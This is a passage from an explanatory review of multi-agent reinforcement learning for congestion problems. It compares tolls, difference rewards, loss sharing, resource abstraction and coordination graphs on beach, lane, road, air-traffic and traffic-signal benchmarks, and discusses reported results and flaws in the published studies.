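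A weakness of the toll formula is that it treats all delay as congestion. When β = 4, a driver held up for 2 minutes by a broken traffic light is charged 8 minutes for it, and the learner's estimates become correspondingly noisier. This problem did not arise in the simulations of Ramos and colleagues because travel time there depends only on load.

Later researchers have tried to learn the counterfactual from data. Adrian Agogino and Tumer proposed approximations in 2004, and Mitchell Colby and colleagues proposed others in 2016. According to Ramos and colleagues, these approximations still need some global information, such as the value of the total, and can take hundreds of thousands of rounds even in small problems. Yang and Liu's guidance signal avoids the counterfactual by comparing the load on a resource with a model of an efficient system, but the difficulty is then in building that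 model.

### Who runs the scheme

When one company trains all the agents, a difference reward or a toll is only a number inside the training program, but when the agents act for people, those people have to accept the reward or toll. Tumer, Welch and Agogino acknowledge that nothing in their scheme stops a driver from gaining by ignoring the agent's advice.

Real tolls do bind drivers, but the tolls alone leave them no better off. At the optimum on Pigou's roads, each of the 500 drivers on the narrow road spends half a minute travelling and pays a toll worth another half minute. Travel time plus toll therefore comes to 1 minute for every driver, the same as at the equilibrium without tolls. The whole saving of 250 minutes goes to whoever collects the money, and drivers gain only if they get it back. Ramos and colleagues list fair redistribution as future work, partly to keep a self-interested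 traffic authority from setting prices for its own profit.

They also set tolls as if all drivers valued time and money alike. In a follow-up, Ramos, Rădulescu and Nowé adjusted the tolls for each driver's trade-off between the two. Drivers could gain by misstating that trade-off, so they added a mechanism that enforces truthfulness. They report that the method minimises congestion on realistic road networks.

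In *D3C*, a team at DeepMind tried to do without an operator by having the agents themselves learn how far to share one another's losses. Each agent divides its own loss (its travel time, say) among the whole group, itself included, in shares that add up to 1. It then learns from the sum of the shares it receives. For example, an agent might keep 0.9 of its own loss and take on 0.3 of a second agent's and 0.5 of a third's. Sharing doesn't change the total loss over all agents, so no money enters or leaves the system. If every agent keeps its whole loss, each learns from its own reward as usual, and if they all split evenly, each learns from the group's average, which amounts to a shared reward.

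At the start of training each agent keeps 99% of its loss. The rule for changing the shares comes from an upper bound on the price of anarchy in the neighbourhood of the agents' current behaviour, because the price of anarchy itself is too hard to compute for most games. In practice the rule is simple:

1. While an agent's loss is falling, it leaves its shares alone.
2. When the loss is rising, it changes them.
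3. Agents that observe only rewards try a random change for a while, and move in the opposite direction if their loss went up in the meantime.

The traffic test puts four drivers on the Braess network where ordinary gradient learners ended at 80/65 of the optimal total. Across 1,000 runs, agents that could adjust their shares averaged a ratio close to 1. They also had shorter average commutes on 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox.

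This evidence is narrower than that for tolls. The drivers in the traffic test had exact gradients of their losses. For agents that see only rewards, the team tested a separate version on small games with two to five players, none of them a road network. Moving towards a shared reward should also bring back the credit assignment problem in larger groups, because each agent's loss would then include part of everyone else's, along with its noise.

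The scheme removes the operator but still relies on the agents' goodwill. Every agent broadcasts its rewards to all the others, which must trust the reports. Each agent must also accept the losses that others assign to it. An agent that secretly ignored them would go back to minimising its own travel time, while the others made room for it on the shortcut. The DeepMind team guarantees only that the total loss stays the same, and relies on design choices and experiments to support the claim that agents will want to take part. It leaves very large populations to future work, suggesting that agents could then share with a few others chosen at random instead of with everyone.

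## Four reward schemes compared on beaches, lanes and roads

On Pigou's two roads, nobody is worse off at the system optimum than at the equilibrium. Some congestion problems are harsher because the best total requires most agents to crowd together so that a few resources stay uncrowded. Researchers have used one such problem, set on a beach, and two related problems to compare own, shared and difference rewards with a fourth scheme, *resource abstraction*, which penalizes crowding measured over groups of resources.

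### The beach

In the beach problem, each agent is a tourist who chooses one section of a beach. A common version has 100 agents and six sections in a row, each with a capacity of 6. A section with x tourists on it has the value

x · e^(−x/6)

This value peaks at 2.21 when x = 6 and falls towards zero as more tourists arrive. The group's performance is the sum of the six values. An episode lasts five steps. In each step an agent observes only its current section and either stays or moves to a neighbouring one.

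The beach has room for 36, so 64 agents are surplus wherever they go. The total depends heavily on how they are distributed.

| Allocation of the 100 agents | Total value |
|---|---|
| 16 or 17 on every section | 6.2 |
| 6 on each of four sections, 38 on each of two | 9.0 |
| 6 on each of five sections, 70 on one | 11.04 |

The last row shows the optimum. The 17th tourist on a section lowers its value by 0.11, but the 70th lowers it by only 0.0001, because hardly any value is left. Surplus tourists therefore do the least harm on a section that is already overcrowded. With up to about 60 agents, an even spread would be best.

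Roads usually behave differently from the beach problem. Under the standard travel-time formula, each extra car adds more to the total delay than the one before, so the optimum never sends all the surplus cars to one of several identical roads. The beach problem is a better model of resources that collapse when overused.

### One decision under four rewards

In this test an agent's own reward is the value of the section it ends up on. Suppose the agents have reached the optimum, and one of the 70 can move to a neighbouring section with 6 tourists. Moving would raise its own reward from 0.0006 to 2.18, so it moves. Others have the same incentive, and the group drifts towards the even spread, with its total of 6.2.

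The move would lower the group's reward by about 0.027, with nearly all of the loss on the section that now has 7 tourists. The shared reward includes both this loss and noise from other agents. The difference reward removes most of that noise.

Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems*, proposed making the loss much larger. The designer first divides the sections into groups. An agent on a section at or below capacity receives its own reward as usual. An agent on an overcrowded section receives

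−X · e^(−X/C)

where X is the number of agents in the whole group of sections and C is the group's combined capacity. Take the grouping 2+1+3, in which the third section forms a group by itself, and let that section hold the 70.

| Reward | If the agent stays among the 70 | If it moves to a section with 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Own | 0.0006 | 2.18 |
| Shared | 11.037 | 11.010 |
| Difference | −0.0001 | −0.027 |
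| Resource abstraction (2+1+3) | −0.0006 | −4.40 (into the group of two) |

Only the own reward favours moving. Resource abstraction favours staying most clearly, with a gap between staying and moving about 160 times as large as the difference reward's.

The size of the groups determines which section the agents overcrowd. Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculated that when every section is full, the first penalty for overcrowding is about −2 in a group of one section and about −11 in a group of five. The penalty then shrinks as the crowd grows, so the agents crowd into the smallest group and stay there.

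### A disagreement about difference rewards

Malialis and colleagues ran Q-learners on the 100-agent beach for 10,000 episodes. With resource abstraction, the agents reached the optimum under the grouping 2+1+3 and came close under three others. All the groupings beat the difference reward, which beat the own and shared rewards. Agents with difference rewards reached the optimum only when episodes lasted 15 steps or more. Agents with resource abstraction reached it at every episode length tested except a single step. In one step, only about 50 agents can get to any one section, so no reward could have produced the crowd of 70 that the optimum requires.

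Malialis and colleagues then tried 1,000 agents on 20 sections with a capacity of 18 each. The optimum of 125.82 puts 658 agents on one section. In five-step episodes, all but one of the groupings beat the difference reward, but no scheme could reach the optimum because the agents start evenly spread and at most 550 of them are within five steps of the same section. With 10 and 20 steps, the grouping 8+1+11 came close to the optimum and still clearly beat the difference reward.

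Rădulescu and colleagues repeated the 100-agent test with the same learning settings and got a different ranking. The difference reward tied for first with all the groupings that had a group of one section. Groupings whose smallest group had two sections came next, followed by 3+3, which still beat the own and shared rewards. This order matches the table of totals above, since agents sacrifice two sections instead of one when the smallest group has two.

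They also noticed that the difference reward printed in the 2016 paper is wrong. For a section with x agents, the paper gives

x · e^(−x/6) − x · e^(−(x−1)/6)

The second term should be the value of the section with one fewer agent, so the factor in front should be x − 1. Rădulescu and colleagues mentioned the mismatch in a footnote but did not test whether it caused the lower score.

The agents can hardly have learned from the printed formula. It simplifies to −0.18 times the own reward, so it punishes agents in proportion to the value of their section. At the optimum, it would give −0.40 to an agent on a good section and almost zero to one of the 70 agents. Agents would leave the good sections and the total would fall towards zero, whereas Rădulescu and colleagues put the 2016 result for difference rewards at around 8. The formula may be a misprint, and the real cause may lie in some other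 detail of the runs.

Malialis and colleagues posted their paper online again in 2019 with the formula corrected. They left the description of the results unchanged, including the statement that the difference reward never reaches the optimum in the main test, and mentioned no new runs. The cause of the disagreement is therefore still unknown.

An earlier study that used the correct formula does not settle the question. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) used 100 agents on five sections with a capacity of 7. The own reward did worst, the shared reward did better, and the difference reward did better still.

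Devlin and colleagues also gave some agents hints. A hint is a bonus for moving towards a section the designer prefers, constructed so that it leaves the equilibria unchanged. One set of hints assigned each agent to a section so that the middle one would be overcrowded. In the single-step version, agents with the difference reward and these hints settled 23.8 times faster than agents with the difference reward alone. Agents with both also did significantly better in the five-step version, which suggests that the difference reward alone does not always produce the best result. A hint that sent agents to slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final total.

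The hints openly use knowledge that resource abstraction uses less visibly. Whoever puts one section in a group of its own has already decided that the beach needs one sacrificed section. Resource abstraction also needs the load, capacity and value formula of each resource, and the difference reward needs nothing more than these on the beach. Resource abstraction might make learning faster, but Rădulescu and colleagues did not find this with 100 agents and did not repeat the test with 1,000.

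### Traffic lanes

The lane problem comes from the 2009 book chapter by Tumer, Agogino and Welch. Malialis and colleagues used it with 500 cars and nine lanes that together have room for 609. Each lane has a weight of 1, 5 or 10, which reflects how much drivers want it. A lane's value is its weight times e⁻¹ up to its capacity, and its weight times e^(−x/capacity) beyond that, where x is the number of cars in the lane. The optimum of 17.66 is reached when every lane stays within its capacity, so no lane has to be overcrowded for the sake of the others.

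Drivers who each receive their own reward should miss it, because the weight-10 lanes remain attractive even when overfull. By the formula, about 367 of these drivers settle in the three weight-10 lanes, which have room for 217, and the total is then about 12.1.

Malialis and colleagues also simulated two accidents after 2,000 episodes. Each accident halved the capacity of one lane and swapped its weight with a neighbour's, leaving room for 509 cars. In a separate test, a quarter of the drivers ignored the system and stayed in their first lane.

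| Reward | Normal conditions | After the accidents | With 25% of drivers not taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Poor | Hit hardest, never recovered | Still poor |
| Shared | Poor | Unaffected, still poor | Still poor |
| Difference | Second best | Slightly affected, short of the optimum | Little affected |
| Resource abstraction | Best | Dropped, then reached the optimum | Little affected, still best |

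The agents recovered without a new grouping, although the researchers had reset the agents' exploration rate when the accidents happened. With 1,000 cars, the problem again resembles the beach problem. The optimal allocation, which scores 17.33, has 558 cars in the first lane, which has room for 167 and a weight of 1, and fills the other eight lanes exactly to capacity. Resource abstraction again performed best.

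These results are more favourable to resource abstraction than the beach results. The printed error is in the beach formula, so it does not directly affect them. But the same researchers produced both sets of results, and whatever caused the beach discrepancy could also affect the lane runs. Rădulescu and colleagues did not rerun the 500-car test.

### Roads that share segments

In the beach and lane problems, using one resource does not affect the others. Rădulescu and colleagues designed a small road network where it does. Fifty drivers travel from A to D by one of three routes: through B, through C, or through B and then C. The network has the same shape as the Braess network, but every road uses the beach's value formula with a capacity of 5. The total is the sum of the five roads' values.

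The optimum is 5.22. One allocation that reaches it sends 42 drivers through C, 4 through B, and 4 through B and then C:

| Road | Drivers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 8 | 1.62 |
| B to D | 4 | 1.80 |
| B to C | 4 | 1.80 |
| A to C | 42 | 0.01 |
| C to D | 46 | 0.005 |

No road carries exactly 5 agents. It works best to leave the road from A to B somewhat overcrowded, because it feeds two roads that would otherwise be nearly empty.

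Agents with difference rewards reached 5.22. Rădulescu and colleagues tried grouping whole routes and then single roads, but no grouping matched that score. The best one grouped the roads from B to D and from B to C and left the other three separate. The formulas suggest it fell short because resource abstraction gives a full reward up to capacity and a sharp penalty beyond it, so the agents have reason to fill both grouped roads to 5. The road from A to B then carries 10, and the total is about 5.05. A reward that changes abruptly at capacity cannot easily keep 4 drivers on one road and 8 on another.

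A bad grouping could do worse than the own and shared rewards. This happened when the two outer routes formed one group and the route through both B and C formed another. That grouping drove agents onto the route through B and C, which congested roads that the other two routes need.

Rădulescu and colleagues then gave the roads the lane formula and raised the weights of the roads from A to C and from B to D. In the optimum, 3.68, agents now overcrowd the route through both B and C. The grouping that had been the worst now reached the optimum, as did the difference reward. A designer can't tell from the grouping alone whether it will do well or badly, and so needs to know roughly what the optimum looks like before training starts. The difference reward worked in both cases without that knowledge. However, the network has only five roads, and Rădulescu and colleagues left larger ones to future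 work.

### Newer uses of the tests

*MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of test problems, includes a version of the beach problem in which tourists care about both crowding and the mix of two types of people on their section. Felten and colleagues ran independent Q-learners with own and shared rewards, using 50 agents on five sections of capacity 3 and 100 agents on five sections of capacity 5. The shared reward led to better results in both settings, but in both the agents found better allocations early, while exploring, than they managed to keep. They conclude that independent learners need some further means of coordination on this problem. They did not test difference rewards or resource abstraction in these runs.

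The collection also contains a Braess network with 4,200 drivers, who care about travel time and a marginal-cost toll. Drivers who cared only about time ended at the equilibrium, with an average trip of 18 against 15 at the optimum. Giving the toll a tenth of the weight shortened trips, and at half the weight or more the drivers reached the optimum. Unlike on Pigou's roads, weighting the toll above half does not move drivers away from the optimum, because the optimum leaves the extra link empty.

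### Who goes to the crowded section

At the beach optimum, 30 agents have a good section and 70 have one that is worth almost nothing. Once the agents explore very little, each repeats what it has learned, so the same 70 end up in the poor section in every episode.

Whether this outcome is efficient depends on what the value formula measures. If x · e^(−x/6) is the combined enjoyment of everybody on a section, adding up the sections gives the correct total, which is 11.04 at the optimum and 6.2 at the even spread. But if it is the enjoyment of each tourist, the sum over all 100 tourists is about 66 at the so-called optimum and about 104 at the even spread. The totals in the tests count each section once, however many people are on it, which fits the first reading, while the own reward fits the second.

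Taking turns is the obvious remedy, but whether it helps depends on the same question. On the first reading, an agent that gets a good section on 30% of days averages 0.11 enjoyment a day, compared with 0.06 under the even spread, so rotation makes everybody better off. On the second reading, the averages are 0.66 and 1.04, so everybody would prefer the even spread. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) develops measures of how well agents alternate in repeated games where a single resource loses its value when too many use it. Such measures could distinguish a group that rotates from one that always sacrifices the same members, which the totals in the beach studies cannot do.

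For road traffic, Michailidis and colleagues measure unfairness as the gap in average travel time between drivers who start from different places. They list taxes, artificial currencies and "karma" schemes among the remedies others have studied. In a karma scheme, agents earn credit by giving way and spend it later on priority. On the beach, a tourist could earn credit by taking the crowded section and spend it on a good section another day.

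## Sharing observations and values with neighbours

A reward scheme changes the signal an agent learns from, but each agent may still learn independently. Agents can also share what they observe, what they have experienced or what they have learned. This sharing does not change the equilibria of a simple congestion game, but it can change how soon the agents reach one and, if there are several, which one.

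### Hunters that share what they see and learn

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether cooperating learners do better than the same number of independent learners, and what drawbacks cooperation has. The agents are hunters that chase randomly moving prey on a small grid. Each hunter runs Q-learning and receives a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every move without one. It sees only the cells around it. A hunter that sees two cells in each direction distinguishes 26 states, because the nearest prey is either in one of 25 cells or out of sight.

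The costs in the table are calculated for two hunters with this field of view.

| Hunters share | Effect compared with independent hunters | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| What they see at each step | Helps if they see far enough, slows training if they do not | About 7 bits per step |
| One common policy | Faster learning, same final skill | About 8 bits per step |
| Separate policies, averaged every 10, 50 or 200 steps | Faster learning, same final skill | 104 values per exchange |
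| The record of each successful hunt | Faster learning, same final skill | About 8 bits per step |
| The records of an expert hunter | Fastest learning | An expert must exist |
| Their positions, when a capture takes two hunters | Slower start, better final skill | 676 situations to learn instead of 26 |

When hunters share sightings, a hunter with no prey in view uses its partner's sighting. Hunters with the longest field of view did better with sharing, both during and after training. Those with the shortest did worse during training, because a short-sighted partner lost the prey before the other hunter could learn to catch up with it.

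Sharing policies or records sped up learning because each hunter also learned from its partner's experience. Tan found no conclusive evidence that one of these methods beats another, apart from learning from an expert. However, if each value takes 32 bits, averaging policies every ten steps requires sending about 333 bits per step, roughly 40 times as many as sharing records.

The last row of the table comes from a harder task, in which two hunters must stand on or next to a prey to catch it. Independent hunters tended to run straight at a prey, and failed whenever they chose different ones. Hunters that could also see each other learned more slowly at first, since they had to learn a response to each of the 676 combinations of prey and partner positions, but they then overtook the independent hunters and stayed ahead. A third hunter would raise the number of combinations to 17,576.

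These results carry over to congestion only in part. Hunters don't get in each other's way, and several can stand on the same cell, so two hunters can both do well with identical policies. If 1,000 drivers follow the same policy, they can cause a traffic jam.

### Values for combinations of actions

An independent learner on the Braess network keeps one value for each route, averaged over all the traffic it has met there. A *joint-action learner* keeps a separate value for each combination of its own action and the actions of the others. This removes much of the non-stationarity, because when the others change their habits, some combinations become more common but the value of each combination stays the same. The learner still has to predict what the others will do, usually by counting their past choices.

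The table of joint-action values soon becomes too large. Spatharis (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Methods for Congestion Problems*, points out that 20 agents with two actions each need more than a million values for every state, and each additional agent doubles that number. The agents would also have to observe one another's actions and try every combination. For 20 agents, trying one combination per second would take twelve days.

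Some congestion problems can be described with few values. If 20 identical drivers choose between two roads, a driver's travel time depends only on the road and how many others chose it, so 40 values are enough. This doesn't work for flights, because they cross different parts of the sky at different times. But most flights never meet each other, so the number of values can be reduced in another way.

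### Coordination graphs

A *coordination graph* has one node for each agent and an edge between any two agents whose choices affect each other directly. Each edge has a table with a value for every pair of actions, and the value of a joint action is the sum of its values on all edges. If 20 agents with two actions each form a ring, the graph needs 80 values per state. Even if every agent affects every other, it needs only 760.

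The saving depends on the assumption that the group's result is a sum of effects between pairs. This is exactly true for a road where delay rises in proportion to load, because each car then slows every other car by a fixed amount. It fails when there is a strict capacity limit. If a sector can take two flights and three are due to enter, any two can enter without a penalty, but all three together incur one. A sum of pair values can't represent this, because if every pair's value is zero, the sum is zero too. Pair values are therefore an approximation for air traffic.

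They can nevertheless help agents to choose between equilibria. Suppose that flights A and B would together overload one sector, and B and C another. An overload costs each flight in it 10. Waiting costs A 3, B 4 and C 3. If only B waits, the total cost is 4. If A and C wait and B leaves on time, the total is 6. Both outcomes are equilibria, so independent learners may end up at either. With pair values, the flights can find the cheaper one by passing messages:

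1. A works out its best reply to each choice B could make, and tells B what it would cost: nothing if B waits, 3 if B does not.
2. C does the same and sends the same two numbers.
3. B adds the messages to its own cost. Waiting comes to 4 + 0 + 0 = 4, and leaving on time to 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, so B waits.

This procedure, called *max-plus*, finds the best joint action if the graph has no loops, but with loops the messages may never converge. Variable elimination finds the best joint action on any graph, but it can be very slow if it handles the agents in a poor order, and finding the best order is itself hard.

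Loops are common in air traffic, because all the flights in an overloaded sector are neighbours of one another. Spatharis therefore dropped the messages and had each flight take the action with the highest sum of values on its own edges. Kravaris, Spatharis and colleagues used the same shortcut in *Resolving Congestions in the Air Traffic Management Domain via Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and found that it gave solutions of comparable quality with much less computation.

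There are two ways to update the values. In the *edge-based* update, each flight divides its reward r equally among its n neighbours, and the table for the pair i and j learns from the two shares:

Qᵢⱼ ← Qᵢⱼ + α (rᵢ/nᵢ + rⱼ/nⱼ + γ Q′ᵢⱼ − Qᵢⱼ)

Here Q′ᵢⱼ is the value of the pair's best known actions in the next state. In the *agent-based* update, each flight calculates the error in its overall estimate and divides it among its edges. Both versions store values per pair. "Agent-based" can also refer to a table for each agent that covers its own action and those of all its neighbours, but such a table grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. On the days Kravaris and colleagues studied, flights had up to 107 neighbours.

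### Flights that learn to wait

Air traffic authorities divide the sky into sectors and limit how many flights may enter each one per hour. When airlines plan more flights than a sector can take, the authorities hold some on the ground. In Europe, the Network Manager does this sector by sector, on a first-come, first-served basis, without considering how a delay affects sectors further along the route. A delayed flight may then overload another sector an hour later.

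In both studies, each flight is an agent with a fixed route. While it is on the ground, it decides at each step whether to wait longer, up to a maximum. Its reward is a large bonus if it passes through no overloaded sector, and otherwise a penalty of 81 euros for each minute it spends in one. A delay cost is also subtracted in both cases, at a rate that depends on the type of aircraft. The 81 euros are an estimate of what a minute of delay costs in Europe. Flights that meet no overload leave on time by rule.

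Kravaris and colleagues describe two flights in an overload as players in a game. Each player would prefer the other to wait, and neither knows the other's costs. The game has two equilibria, one for each choice of who waits.

Spatharis first tested the learners on artificial cases with 100 aircraft and 16 sectors. All of them removed every overload when each sector could take at least seven aircraft, but some overloads remained at lower capacities. The next tests used real flight plans for three days over Spain and ran for 10,000 simulated rounds, with exploration practically ending at round 7,200. Independent, edge-based and agent-based learners all ended with no overloads on any of the three days, but they imposed different amounts of delay to do so.

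| Flights that day | Average delay per flight, independent | Edge-based | Agent-based | Delayed flights, independent | Edge-based | Agent-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,676 | 0.25 min | 0.19 min | 0.21 min | 65 | 63 | 65 |
| 3,529 | 1.24 min | 0.99 min | 1.07 min | 291 | 276 | 249 |
| 5,544 | 1.06 min | 0.75 min | 0.93 min | 704 | 618 | 536 |

The edge-based learners produced 20% to 29% less delay than the independent ones. The agent-based learners produced 12% to 16% less, and delayed the fewest flights on the two harder days. On the first two days, the independent learners settled on their delays much sooner, but those delays were longer.

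Kravaris and colleagues then compared independent and edge-based learners on five busy days in 2016. Each day had 5,408 to 6,000 flights and started with 26 to 53 overloads. They ran each method 20 times for 15,000 rounds, and both methods again removed every overload. The next table also gives the delays that the Network Manager actually imposed. All its figures leave out delays of less than four minutes.

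| Day | Average delay per flight, independent | Edge-based | Network Manager | Delayed flights, independent | Edge-based | Network Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July | 0.37 min | 0.11 min | 0.95 min | 221 | 70 | 254 |
| 3 September | 0.91 min | 0.90 min | 0.73 min | 350 | 203 | 280 |
| 4 August | 1.07 min | 0.87 min | 0.38 min | 375 | 219 | 146 |
| 13 August | 1.52 min | 1.27 min | 1.15 min | 640 | 482 | 415 |
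| 2 July | 1.80 min | 1.73 min | 1.66 min | 463 | 454 | 498 |

Edge-based learning cut the average delay by 70% on 12 July, by 16% to 19% on the two August days, and by 4% on 2 July, the hardest of the five. On 3 September the difference was well within the variation between runs. Independent learners again settled sooner, before round 10,000, while the edge-based learners needed longer.

The benefit is not evenly spread across flights. On 3 September, both methods imposed almost the same total delay, but the edge-based learners delayed 203 flights and the independent learners 350, so each delayed flight waited on average about 26 minutes with the edge-based learners and 15 with the independent ones. On 4 August, the averages were about 22 and 16 minutes. On those two days, the independent learners came closer to one of the researchers' stated aims, which was to avoid penalising a small number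 of flights.

The results for learning are not directly comparable with the Network Manager's. Kravaris and colleagues write in their introduction that learning reduced the average delay considerably in most cases, but their results show this only for 12 July. On the other four days the Network Manager imposed less delay, but it left most overloads for controllers to handle on the day. On 4 August, its delays resolved only 2 of 33 overloads.

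It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the pair values. Across all its edges, an edge-based flight learns from its own full reward and a share of each neighbour's reward, while an independent flight in the 2019 study learns only from its own reward. The two kinds of flight therefore differ in what they are rewarded for as well as in what they know. Neither study includes independent learners that receive their neighbours' shares, so part of the improvement might be available without tables for pairs.

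### Later work on air traffic

Other researchers have chosen different agents. In an earlier study, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino placed an agent at each of a set of fixed points in the sky, where it could space out, hold or reroute aircraft. Personalised rewards reduced congestion by up to 80% compared with one global reward. Kravaris's group later applied hierarchical learners to the same problem of flights and sectors. In *A Deep Ensemble Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Air Traffic Control*, Ghosh, Laguna and colleagues (2020) adjusted the speeds of aircraft already in the air. Their system learns when to follow a model that uses only local information and when to follow one that uses wider information. On real data with thousands of aircraft, it clearly outperformed three existing methods.

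*Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation*, a 2025 study, makes each sector an agent that schedules the departures of the flights assigned to it, for example in 5-minute steps up to half an hour. This leaves far fewer agents to coordinate, but the number of schedules each agent can choose from still grows exponentially with its number of flights. With seven possible departure times per flight, a sector with ten flights has about 280 million possible schedules.

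The newest studies let aircraft observe their neighbours through a *graph neural network*, which combines information from any number of them. This replaces separate tables for each pair, so the same trained network can work for groups of different sizes. Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, applied this to small aircraft, such as air taxis, that must share narrow corridors without a controller. They trained three aircraft jointly. Each then acts on its own position, its two nearest neighbours and information the network passes on from aircraft further away. They tested the trained network with three, five and ten aircraft, on a single corridor, two in a row and one that splits.

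| Corridors | Aircraft | Reached the goal in time | Time until all arrived | Share of corridor time spent too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 3 | 99% | 61 s | 1% |
| Single | 10 | 92% | 86 s | 14% |
| Two in a row | 3 | 98% | 97 s | 1% |
| Two in a row | 10 | 83% | 103 s | 17% |
| Split | 3 | 90% | 88 s | 2% |
| Split | 10 | 87% | 110 s | 12% |

In Aloor and Balakrishnan's study, the aircraft coped with more than three times the traffic they had trained with, and none collided. At ten aircraft, however, they often came too close, meaning less than 300 metres apart, at which point a real system would step in. The study did not include aircraft without the graph network or aircraft trained independently, so it doesn't measure how much the shared observations contribute. *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (2026) uses the same approach for networks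 of corridors.

### Traffic signals

At a road junction, the agent is the traffic light. Junctions affect one another because the cars that one light releases join the queue at the next. A single controller for the whole network would need an enormous table to cover every combination of junction states. Suppose each junction has four incoming lanes, each with a low, medium or high queue, and four phases, each giving green to a different lane. One junction then has 324 states, and nine junctions together have about 4 × 10²².

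Researchers have long used one learner per traffic junction, and have argued over how much each needs to know about the others. James Ault and Guni Sharon's 2021 RESCO benchmark compared several published controllers on the same realistic simulated networks. Deep Q-learning with a separate learner at each junction beat more elaborate methods in many cases, provided the junctions had realistic layouts and good sensors. Several of the earlier methods performed poorly when the sensors or layouts changed.

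However, agents called independent can still have partly shared rewards. *Convergence of Multiagent Learning Systems for Traffic control* (Sen and Bhatnagar, 2025) analyses a 2014 method in which each junction learns separately, observes only its own queues and chooses a green time of, for example, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Its cost is the average queue over its own lanes and those of all neighbouring junctions.

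This reward is sensible for the same reason that difference rewards work. Within one signal cycle, a junction can change only its own queues and those next to it, so any change it makes to the neighbourhood's total queue equals the change in the whole network's total. The reward therefore gives the junction the right incentive for that cycle and leaves out the noise from the rest of the city. A junction that counted only its own queue would have no reason to stop sending cars into a street that is already full. Over several cycles the cars travel further, and the neighbourhood reward no longer captures all of a junction's effects.

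Sen and Bhatnagar set out to prove that such learners converge. Their argument has four steps:

1. They write the Q-values of all junctions as one long list, and treat each update as a step towards a target plus random noise.
2. They show that the target is a *contraction*. If two lists of Q-values differ by at most some amount, their targets differ by at most β times that amount, where the discount factor β is less than 1.
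3. They show that the noise averages zero and that its variance is limited.
4. They apply a standard theorem, by which the list then converges to a single fixed point, under the same conditions on exploration and learning rates as for a single Q-learner.

The second step removes the main difficulty by assuming, in the equations for the target, that a junction's expected cost and next state depend only on its own state and action. On a real street they also depend on what the neighbours do. If a light lets through one car every two seconds, a neighbour that switches from 10 to 30 seconds of green sends 15 cars instead of 5. The value of a short green at the next junction therefore changes whenever the neighbour changes its policy. Earlier in the paper, Sen and Bhatnagar themselves describe each junction's cost as a function of all its neighbours' actions. The proof covers junctions whose surroundings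 behave in a fixed way, which amounts to applying the known single-agent result to each junction separately.

A smaller gap is that exploration may fade so fast that an agent stops trying some actions, as in the convergence proof for toll-based Q-learning. Another is that Sen and Bhatnagar do not show that the fixed point, where learning does reach it, gives the shortest delays for the network. They also cite a theorem that systems almost always settle if an increase in any one component pushes all the others up. That could be a more promising route to a proof for interacting junctions, but they do not check whether traffic signals meet the condition.

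### Drivers who pass on travel times

Drivers on the same roads can share what they have learned while each pursues its own goal. dos Santos and Bazzan (2021), in *Sharing diverse information gets driver agents to learn faster*, simulated 752 vehicles crossing a grid of 25 junctions, with eight different combinations of origin and destination. Drivers decided which road to take next at every junction, rather than choosing from a list of routes. Each driver ran Q-learning on its own travel times, with a bonus for reaching its destination.

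Each junction has a device that exchanges data with passing cars. A driver reports how long the last road took and receives recent travel times for the roads it could take next. It then updates its Q-values with these times as if it had driven those roads itself. The reports stay local, so a driver receives no data about distant roads.

After 20,000 simulated seconds, the average trip took about 483 seconds with this exchange and about 676 without it. Later the two groups reached the same average. As with Tan's hunters, sharing experience sped up learning but did not change the final result, as expected, since each driver's reward was still its own travel time. dos Santos and Bazzan conclude that the drivers reached the user equilibrium every time, but they did not compute that equilibrium separately. A standard method for finding it, which assigns each vehicle a fixed route, ended at about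 560 seconds, compared with about 470 for the learners. The two methods cannot have reached the same equilibrium, perhaps because the learners could change roads during a trip.

The drivers did not need all the messages, and it mattered which travel time the device passed on.

| What drivers received | Average trip after 20,000 seconds |
|---|---|
| No messages | 676 s |
| Recent average, 25% of messages delivered | 501 s |
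| Recent average, 50% delivered | 467 s |
| Recent average, 75% delivered | 461 s |
| Recent average, all delivered | 483 s |
| Latest travel time only | 467 s |
| Highest travel time | 472 s |
| Lowest travel time | 538 s |

Losing a quarter or half of the messages made trips 3% to 5% shorter. dos Santos and Bazzan explain this by diversity, since drivers who have received different information make different choices. An effect this small is weak evidence on its own. The result for the lowest travel time is clearer. One lucky trip on an empty road makes that road look fast to everyone who passes the device afterwards, and they all take it.

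### When shared information causes crowding

It can help if some drivers don't learn which road is faster, as a simple example shows. Two identical roads each take x/1000 minutes when x drivers use them. Of 1,000 drivers, 600 use the first road and 400 use the second, so their total travel time is 520 minutes. An even split would give the lowest total, 500 minutes. Now every driver learns that the second road is faster, and each of the 600 switches with probability p.

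| Share of the 600 who switch | Drivers on the first and second road | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 and 400 | 520 minutes |
| One sixth | 500 and 500 | 500 minutes |
| One third | 400 and 600 | 520 minutes |
| Half | 300 and 700 | 580 minutes |
| All | 0 and 1,000 | 1,000 minutes |

The information is correct, and a driver who is the only one to act on it gains, but the group is worse off once more than a third act on it at the same time. Anything that makes drivers respond differently or at different times reduces this risk, including lost messages, low learning rates and reports that differ between junctions. Copying learned policies worked well for Tan's hunters, but dos Santos and Bazzan warn against it for drivers because everyone would then behave alike. They also report that in a 2020 study by Ana Bazzan and Franziska Klügl, drivers who shared their experiences through a travel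 app could get worse results.

Crowding can also happen slowly, without many drivers switching routes at once. On the Braess network, feedback on routes they had not taken led Q-learners to the equilibrium, where trips are longer than in the cycles that stale estimates produce. Sharing helped on the grid of 25 junctions because drivers without shared information were still wandering about, and almost any settled pattern was better than that.

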